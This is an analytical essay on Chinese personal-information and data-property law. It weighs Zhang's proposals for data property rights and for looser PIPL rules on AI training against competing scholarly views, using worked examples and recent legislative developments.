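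Small companies have lighter duties under new rules described in the University of Hong Kong's *PIPL China Simplifies Compliance for Small-Scale Personal Information Handlers* (2026). Since 1 September 2026, qualifying businesses that hold information on fewer than 100,000 people have had simpler notice and consent procedures and longer intervals between audits. The law firm Reed Smith, in *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026), sees these rules and those for large handlers as one strategy of grading duties by size.

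### Zhang's case for a data property right

The platforms that would carry these duties also want secure rights in the data they collect. In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy document on data, which lawyers call the "Twenty Data Measures". It divides data into public, enterprise and personal data, and proposes separate rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to market products made from it. As policy, it does not itself create rights that a court can enforce. Article 127 of the Civil Code says only that where other laws protect data, those laws apply.

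Zhang published two articles in 2023 on how to turn the policy into law. In *On Data Property Rights as a New Type of Property Right*, he argues that the law has always recognized new kinds of property as the economy produced new kinds of wealth. It protected land and goods through ownership, then inventions and creative works through intellectual property. He proposes that a third kind of right should now cover data, enforceable against everyone, including people who have no contract with the holder.

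Zhang's main reason for giving this right to processors is their labour. In *Rights Allocation for Structural Separation of Data Property Rights*, he writes that part of the value of data comes from the work of collecting and processing them, so the law should reward whoever did that work. He also argues on economic grounds that processors are the ones who can put data to productive use.

The right has four powers:

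- **Possession:** the company holds the data through its servers, passwords and technical defences.
- **Use:** it can analyse the data to improve its decisions or build new products.
- **Profit:** it can charge others for access or for products made from the data.
- **Disposal:** it can sell the data or destroy them.

These powers are less exclusive than ownership of a car. Many people can use the same data without wearing them out, and Zhang accepts that no one should monopolize them. A company's right covers only its particular collection, so another company that lawfully collects the same or similar information does not infringe it.

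Property rights in personal information are harder to assign because the person described also has a claim. Zhang separates personality interests from property interests. The individual keeps the claims that protect dignity and safety, while the processor gets the whole property interest. He gives three reasons for not giving individuals a share. One person's information is worth so little that running a payment system would cost more than it paid out. People's information would fetch different prices, which he thinks would make them unequal as persons. Individual property claims would also obstruct ordinary data processing.

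Zhang presents this as a development of his earlier formula. To encourage the use of ordinary information, the law must require individuals to give up some of their interests in it. The formula left open who should get the money, and in 2023 he answered that the company should. This is less balanced than the phrase "three sides" suggests, though individuals keep their power to refuse and delete.

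The argument about cost is convincing for a single phone number or lunch order. It is weaker for someone with a rare disease whose medical records a drug company badly wants. The labour argument has a similar difficulty, because customers work too. Wang Liming (2023), in *How to Establish Rights in Data*, supports rights for processors and replies that users create information automatically in daily life, without extra labour. This is true of a location log, but not of a careful 300-word restaurant review. A company may deserve some reward for its labour, but it needs a further argument to justify making that reward a right against the whole world.

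### The case against, and Shen's alternative

Zhou Hanhua (2023), in *Misconceptions about Rights in Data*, thinks China should not create such rights. He uses Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's 1972 distinction between property rules and liability rules. A property rule forbids taking a thing unless the holder agrees to a price, while a liability rule allows the taking but requires compensation afterwards. Property rules suit things with clear boundaries and few parties, such as houses. Data have unclear boundaries and many parties handle them at once, so Zhou believes only liability rules can work.

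He also finds that the law already protects companies' data well. Chinese courts treat the copying of a competitor's data as unfair competition, as when Dianping, a review site, sued the search company Baidu for taking its reviews. Courts in Zhejiang province decided ten civil cases about companies' data between 2016 and mid-2021, and found unfair competition in nine. Criminal law covers hacking and the theft of trade secrets.

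Zhou's two points are hard to reconcile. If criminal penalties and consent requirements already protect data as strongly as a property rule would, as he says, then strong protection is evidently possible. His second point is still a serious objection to Zhang, because a new right would add less to the existing protection.

Zhou also worries that too many rights would block the use of data. The legal scholar Michael Heller called this problem the tragedy of the anticommons, in which nobody uses a resource because many people can each veto its use. In 2017, the European Union considered a property right for producers of machine-generated data. It dropped the idea after businesses and others objected, and its 2022 Data Act proposal instead required holders to share data with users. Zhou likewise reads the Twenty Data Measures as playing down ownership and promoting use, whereas Zhang reads them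 as pointing towards a property right.

Wang Liming replies that unfair competition law is too narrow, because it covers disputes between competing businesses and does not settle who can license data or use it as collateral. Its general clauses also leave judges wide discretion. Reviews on Dianping often lack the originality that copyright requires, and because they are always public, trade secret law does not protect them.

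In 2020, Shen Weixing, a civil lawyer at Tsinghua University, suggested instead that whoever originates the data should own them, while the processor holds a usufruct, a right to use and profit from something that belongs to someone else. He modeled this on state-owned land in China, which others can hold rights to use. His *Data Property Rights* (2023) treats the rights to hold, process and market data in the Twenty Data Measures as forms the usufruct takes at different stages.

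Zhang rejects the idea that a company's right derives from the individual's because he believes it conflicts with the labour theory and with the separation of personality from property. Shen's scheme has the advantage of leaving the person who generated the data with something of economic value, at least in principle. But it also gives millions of users a layer of ownership, which makes Zhou's anticommons more likely. Zhang's version largely avoids that danger because it gives users no property and lets other companies collect the same facts. However, his right adds less to existing law, and mainly provides clearer rules for licensing, lending and suing someone who is not a competitor.

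### One dinner order

Suppose a man in Wuhan orders beef noodles through a delivery platform at 11.40 on most Friday nights. For each order, the platform records his name, phone number, address and request for unsweetened tea, along with the dish, the price of 38 yuan and the rider's route.

An insurance company offers to buy the full records. Zhang's theory gives the platform a property right in them, but that right alone does not allow a sale, because the records are still personal information. Under the August 2026 draft, a large platform that relies on consent must tell the customer who the buyer is and why it wants the records, and get his separate consent. Replacing his name with a number does not change this. Zhang treats such de-identified records as personal information, and an address with a regular Friday order would soon reveal whose they are.

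The platform could sell a restaurant chain a table of noodle orders by district and hour. If nobody can trace the figures back to individuals, Zhang would let the platform sell them without asking its customers or paying them. But anonymization is easy to get wrong. If a district has only one midnight order, the neighbours could work out who placed it. Because platforms can trade data freely only once it is anonymous, they have a strong reason to call their records anonymous too early.

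The noodle shop also has a claim. Wang Liming would let the shop look up, copy and correct its own sales data, but generally not have the data deleted. If the shop runs its own ordering system, it may hold a separate property right in much the same facts. Under Zhang's limited exclusivity, the platform could not stop the shop from selling its own figures to the restaurant chain, but a rival that copied the platform's database would infringe the platform's right.

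The customer can ask the platform to delete his order history and the label "late-night eater". Under the August draft, the platform must act promptly or explain within 15 working days why it cannot. If another law requires it to keep transaction records for a fixed period, it can store them but must stop using them for anything except security. He cannot remove his noodle orders from the anonymous district total, and deleting the platform's copy does not delete one that the insurer lawfully bought earlier. He has to ask the insurer to delete that copy, which is one practical reason for making the platform name the buyer before the sale.

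## Personal information in AI training and proposals for legislation

Deleting personal information becomes even harder after a company has used it to train a generative AI model, a program that learns from a huge body of text or images (the training corpus) how to produce similar material. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers so that the program predicts the corpus better. The finished model consists of those numbers and has no separate entry for each person, so its developer cannot simply look someone up and remove them. Yet models sometimes reproduce passages from the corpus, including names and addresses.

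Zhang's 2024 article on training corpora starts from the premise that the law should support innovation. To meet AI providers' need for personal information, he would interpret the PIPL more loosely at the training stage or make exceptions to it. In return, providers would have strict security duties. This arrangement resembles "two ends, three sides", but a provider's freedom to use information depends first on whether it is already public, rather than on how sensitive it is.

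Lin (2025) shares this starting point. In a study of what limits the supply of AI training data in China, Lin finds that the data are scarce, scattered and often of poor quality. Lin recommends "easy in, strict out" supervision, with light controls on what enters a corpus and tighter controls on what comes out.

### Information already public

Article 27 of the PIPL lets a processor handle lawfully published personal information within a "reasonable scope", whether the person it concerns or someone else published it. That person can expressly refuse, and the processor needs consent if the handling would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests. Liu Xiaochun's *Rules for the Protection and Use of Disclosed Personal Information* (2022) describes this as reducing the individual's power to decide to an opt-out.

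Zhang would bring training within this rule by reading the purpose of publication broadly. Wang Wanqing (2026), in *Legal Use of Publicly Available Personal Data in Machine Learning*, cites his article for a distinction between voluntary and compulsory publication. If people publish information themselves, the law can presume that they consent to others handling it. If a statute requires publication, later uses must fit the purpose of that requirement.

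Wang supports the broad reading for both voluntary posts and compulsory publications. Wang argues that people who post something online should expect strangers to copy it, and that training extracts statistical patterns rather than facts about one person. Wang concedes that training may depart from the purpose of a compulsory publication, but argues that general-purpose models serve many public goals and so fit that purpose indirectly. The argument about public goals is unconvincing because almost any useful product serves some public goal, so the test would exclude very little. The argument about voluntary posts is stronger, though less so for a post from 2009, when hardly anyone could have expected a chatbot to learn from it.

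*The Challenge of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Personal Information Protection and Its Risk Regulation* (2024) finds that generative AI can hardly meet the reasonable-scope test, whether judged by the original purpose or by the context in which people shared the information, and it recommends new rules for public information. If that is right, Zhang's broad reading is in fact a change to the law, which legislators should make openly. He mentions exceptions, which leaves room for such legislation.

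The right to refuse is also hard to use, because people seldom know who has collected their information. Wang describes a July 2025 complaint that the AI search function in WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had compiled a user's "CV" and shown articles mentioning their name. Tencent replied that the function used only public information. That user could see the result, but someone whose name is in a training corpus may never find out.

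Wang would therefore require developers to publicly describe their data sources and methods, tell users when training may involve their data and how to opt out, and keep detailed source records for regulators. Wang models these proposals on the European Commission's July 2025 template for summarizing training content and a California disclosure law that took effect in January 2026. Zhang's approach needs similar disclosure, since people can only opt out of training they know about.

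### Consent for everything else

Zhang still requires consent for information that is not public. This follows the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven Chinese agencies issued in 2023. Article 7 applies to both pre-training and later "optimization training" (in the English translation on the legal database CYRILLA) and requires lawful sources of data. If the data includes personal information, the provider must have consent or another ground in a law or administrative regulation. The measures create no special ground for training.

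Zhang would make consent easier to obtain and use by reading purpose limitation more loosely and adjusting the rules on notice and consent. The PIPL requires a clear purpose, handling directly related to that purpose, and new consent if the purpose changes. When an AI company collects a conversation, it often cannot say which future models will be trained on it. On a looser reading, the company could perhaps describe training in general terms and ask for consent once instead of for every model.

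That would save a lot of trouble, but it would also make consent less informative. A notice that conversations may help "improve our services" covers both correcting a chatbot's grammar and building a new product. The company should at least mention training explicitly and let users refuse it without losing access to the chatbot.

Some months before Zhang, Wan Meixiu (2024) proposed a bigger change in *The Challenge and Governance Path of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Personal Information Protection*. Wan would replace strict informed consent with "weak consent", and limits based on purpose with limits based on risk. A provider could then use information for a new purpose if the risk stayed low. Zhang's proposal stays closer to the PIPL because he would still require a purpose, even if a broad one.

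*A Normative Framework for Personal Information Utilization in Generative Artificial Intelligence* recommends tiered consent, with different rules for different classes of information, and a relative standard of anonymization. Under the PIPL, information counts as anonymized only if nobody can identify the person from it and the process cannot be reversed. Under a relative standard, it usually counts as anonymized if the particular holder could not realistically identify the person with the means available to it.

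Tiered consent fits well with Zhang's wish to protect sensitive information more strictly. Relative anonymization is riskier because it could take a whole corpus outside the PIPL, and people would then lose their rights under that law to see or delete their information. A developer that has removed the name from an old post may be unable to identify its author, but a user who already knows the author's town and job might be able to identify them with the finished model's help. Any relative standard should therefore cover identification by the model's users as well as by its developer.

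### What individuals can still demand

Zhang recognizes that rising technical barriers weaken individuals' position, so he wants them to keep their claims against providers. But he accepts that technical constraints limit what they can obtain. These limits matter most for deletion. A company can remove a post from its stored corpus, but removing the post's influence from a trained model is much harder, and training a new model from scratch may be very expensive.

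When deletion is technically difficult, Article 47 of the PIPL already requires the processor to stop handling the information except to store and secure it. This rule is hard to apply to an AI model. Under a strict reading, one person's request might force a company to shut down the whole model. A more workable reading would require the company to exclude the information from future training and block answers that reveal it. The company should have to prove that anything more is technically infeasible, since it could otherwise call every expensive request impossible.

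Because deletion after training is unreliable, precautions beforehand matter more. Zhang says providers should strictly perform their security duties, including technical measures, to minimize the risk to personal information. Wang cites his recommendation that providers warn users who try to extract other people's information from a model and restrict malicious users. Wang adds that developers should remove identifying details before training and check outputs before users see them.

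Caixin Global's *China's AI boom raises the stakes for personal data protection* (2026) points out that frequent conversations with chatbots create new risks. The August 2026 draft rules for large processors include encryption, access controls and de-identification, which would help with those risks. These measures would help less when a model's output falsely gives a real person a criminal record. That person needs a correction, and the provider may have to override the model's answer because it cannot find a single wrong entry to edit.

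### The regulatory compliance defence

Zhang wants administrative regulators to lead the whole system. In *Personal Information Protection in the Context of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ye Xiongbiao agrees that the state needs a strong role but doubts that the existing rules can work. Ye argues that generative AI handles data automatically, on a huge scale and in varied ways, and that current rules neither protect users properly nor curb wider social risks. Ye would make risk prevention central and use the state's coercive power to control designers and developers as well as providers.

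The difference shows up when everyone has consented. Suppose a model is trained on millions of messages that people volunteered, and swindlers then use it to imitate people's relatives. Looser consent rules would not prevent this, and a victim whose messages were never in the training data has no claim over it. Ye's approach is better suited to that danger, but a regulator concerned with risks to society could overlook serious harm to one person, so private claims for damages are still necessary.

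Under Zhang's most contentious proposal, a provider that infringed someone's rights and interests in personal information and caused harm could defend itself by showing that it had met administrative requirements and so was not at fault. Article 69 of the PIPL requires the processor to prove that it was not at fault, so this defence could decide many cases.

Suppose a chatbot gives a stranger a woman's home address, and he turns up at her door. She can show the chatbot's answer and what followed, but not whether the developer filtered addresses out of the training data or ignored an engineer's warning. If she had to prove fault, she would probably lose before the company had to defend itself. Article 69 instead requires the company, which has the records, to prove that it was not at fault.

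It is also hard for the company to prove that it was careful with billions of documents, because a court can almost always think of one more filter it might have used. Zhang's defence gives the company a definite list of things to prove. But once it has produced its audit reports and filings, the woman may have to find the flaw in its system herself, even though Article 69 was supposed to spare her that.

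There are good reasons to give providers some defence in court if they have met published requirements. Providers can plan around such requirements and would have more reason to meet them, and judges are poorly placed to design data filters. But regulations tend to lag behind the technology, and the company may know about dangers that the regulator does not. The state also wants a successful AI industry, so it may set the requirements low.

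Compliance can also consist mostly of paperwork. Article 54 of the PIPL requires regular compliance audits, and detailed measures for them took effect in May 2025 (Gong Lin and Pan Kaiwen, 2025). Passing an audit is some evidence that a company is careful, but it gives little assurance that an engineer hasn't since switched off a filter.

A court could treat compliance as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence. Zhou, Meng and Li (2025) recommend in *Judicial Application of Technical Standards in Personal Information Protection Cases* that judges first find the legal basis for a decision and then work out how a technical standard relates to it. Similarly, in American tort law, compliance with a statute is evidence of reasonable care but does not rule out negligence.

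This weaker version is better. Compliance should count heavily if the regulator had considered the danger that caused the harm and the provider had no reason to do more, but it should count for little once the provider knows of a specific problem. Wang would treat a provider as infringing a person's rights if it receives a request to stop, can act and does nothing. A compliance certificate issued before the request should not excuse that failure to act.

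Even under the stronger version, the woman could still demand that the company block her address. Zhang's defence concerns fault, and under the Civil Code a claim to stop a continuing infringement does not depend on fault. But she would get no compensation for the stranger's visit unless someone else had to pay.

### A doctor, a forum and a private chat

If a hospital website lists a cardiologist's name, photograph, clinic hours and research interests, Zhang would let an AI provider train on the profile without asking her, because it is lawfully public and its purpose is to inform patients. A model that answers health questions is close to that purpose, and so is a general chatbot if the purpose is read broadly. Wang would still exclude facial data from the training corpus unless there is a strong need for it and the cardiologist separately consents.

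The cardiologist can refuse, and the provider should then leave her profile out of later training. However, Ning Yuan argues in a 2022 article on disclosed information as a lawful ground for processing that a refusal has no effect if the law required publication and the refusal would defeat the purpose of publication. This exception might cover an official register of licensed doctors, but probably not her research interests. If the model generates a false statement that she has lost her licence, she can demand a correction, and the provider should at least prevent the model from repeating it.

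A harder case is the man who writes about his drinking problem on a forum with about 40 regular readers. If only approved members can read the post, it is not public, and Zhang would require consent. If anyone can open the page, the post is public under Ning's definition, because unspecified third parties can access it. Zhang's broad reading of purpose would then normally allow training on it, even though the man was writing for a few people he knew.

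*On the Fair Use of Relatively Public Personal Information* rejects this all-or-nothing choice. Drawing on a Chinese case about the video app Douyin, it examines whether the limited publication was lawful, whether the processor had to notify the person, and how far the processing may go. This approach matches the man's expectations better than Ning's definition does, but it is difficult to apply in a program that collects millions of pages, since the program cannot easily determine how many readers someone had in mind.

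His post is also about his health, which makes it sensitive. Wang would require separate consent even though the page is public, and Zhang's general view that sensitive information needs stricter protection supports this. A provider that follows Zhang's whole approach should therefore leave the post out of its training corpus unless the man agrees. If the post is already there, he can demand its deletion and ask the provider to block answers that connect him with drinking. He probably can't make the provider retrain a finished model.

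In the third case, a user asks a chatbot how to help his sister, who has bipolar disorder, and mentions his own debts. The conversation is private, so the provider needs his consent to train on it. On Zhang's view, a general notice about training might be enough for the ordinary parts, but the PIPL requires separate consent for sensitive information. The user can ask to see the stored chat and have it deleted, and he can withdraw his consent to later training.

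His sister has not consented, and she may not know that the chat exists. Wang describes a case in which Tencent sued the company Lianyun Tianxia for collecting WeChat data about its users and the people they chatted with. The court found unfair competition, partly because the collection harmed the security of users' information. The ruling protected those people indirectly, through Tencent's commercial claim. The sister could demand deletion herself if she found out about the chat, but removing her name and diagnosis before training would help her more.

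### Chinese AI legislation in late 2026

China still has no general AI statute. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the PIPL, the Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law govern most of the field. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, which requires the state to support innovation and strengthen ethics and safety supervision but sets no detailed duties for companies.

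On 11 May 2026 the State Council published a legislative plan to speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan, which Legal Daily quotes alongside it, is more cautious. Under that plan, the responsible bodies will carry out research and drafting, and the legislature will review the work when appropriate. Caixin reported in November that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, had again promised faster work on a basic AI law. Three days after Wang spoke, the legislature ended a session without adopting an AI statute. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), it adopted several other laws at that session and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

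Scholars disagree about how quickly to legislate. Mei Xiaying argues in *The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) that the time for a unified law has not fully arrived, partly because such a law should have a new and systematic subject of its own. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which excerpts an interview with the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, favours specific rules first and a comprehensive law later. Its priorities for the next three to five years include the lawful use of training data and the allocation of liability, both of which Zhang's article discusses.

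Other scholars wrote complete draft AI laws in 2024. Zhang is not among the eight contributors to *Artificial Intelligence Law: Necessity and Feasibility* (2024), a forum on these proposals, and he does not appear to have published a separate proposal for an AI statute in a journal or in official media. His known position on the subject comes from his training-corpus article.

That article proposes less than a general AI law. Courts and regulators could adopt much of the proposal by interpreting "reasonable scope" and purpose limitation more broadly. An outright exception to consent would need firmer legal authority, but not necessarily an amendment to the PIPL, because Article 13 already allows other laws and administrative regulations to provide grounds for processing personal information without consent. The State Council could therefore issue a regulation that creates such a ground for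 AI training. The agencies that issued the 2023 measures could not do this on their own, because their rules rank below administrative regulations.

The compliance defence should preferably be set out in a statute, because it changes who is likely to bear a loss. Legislators would have to decide which administrative requirements count and whether meeting them settles the question of fault or is only evidence. They could also require a provider that relies on the defence to give its audit reports and records of earlier complaints to the injured person, who would then have a fair chance to contest the defence.
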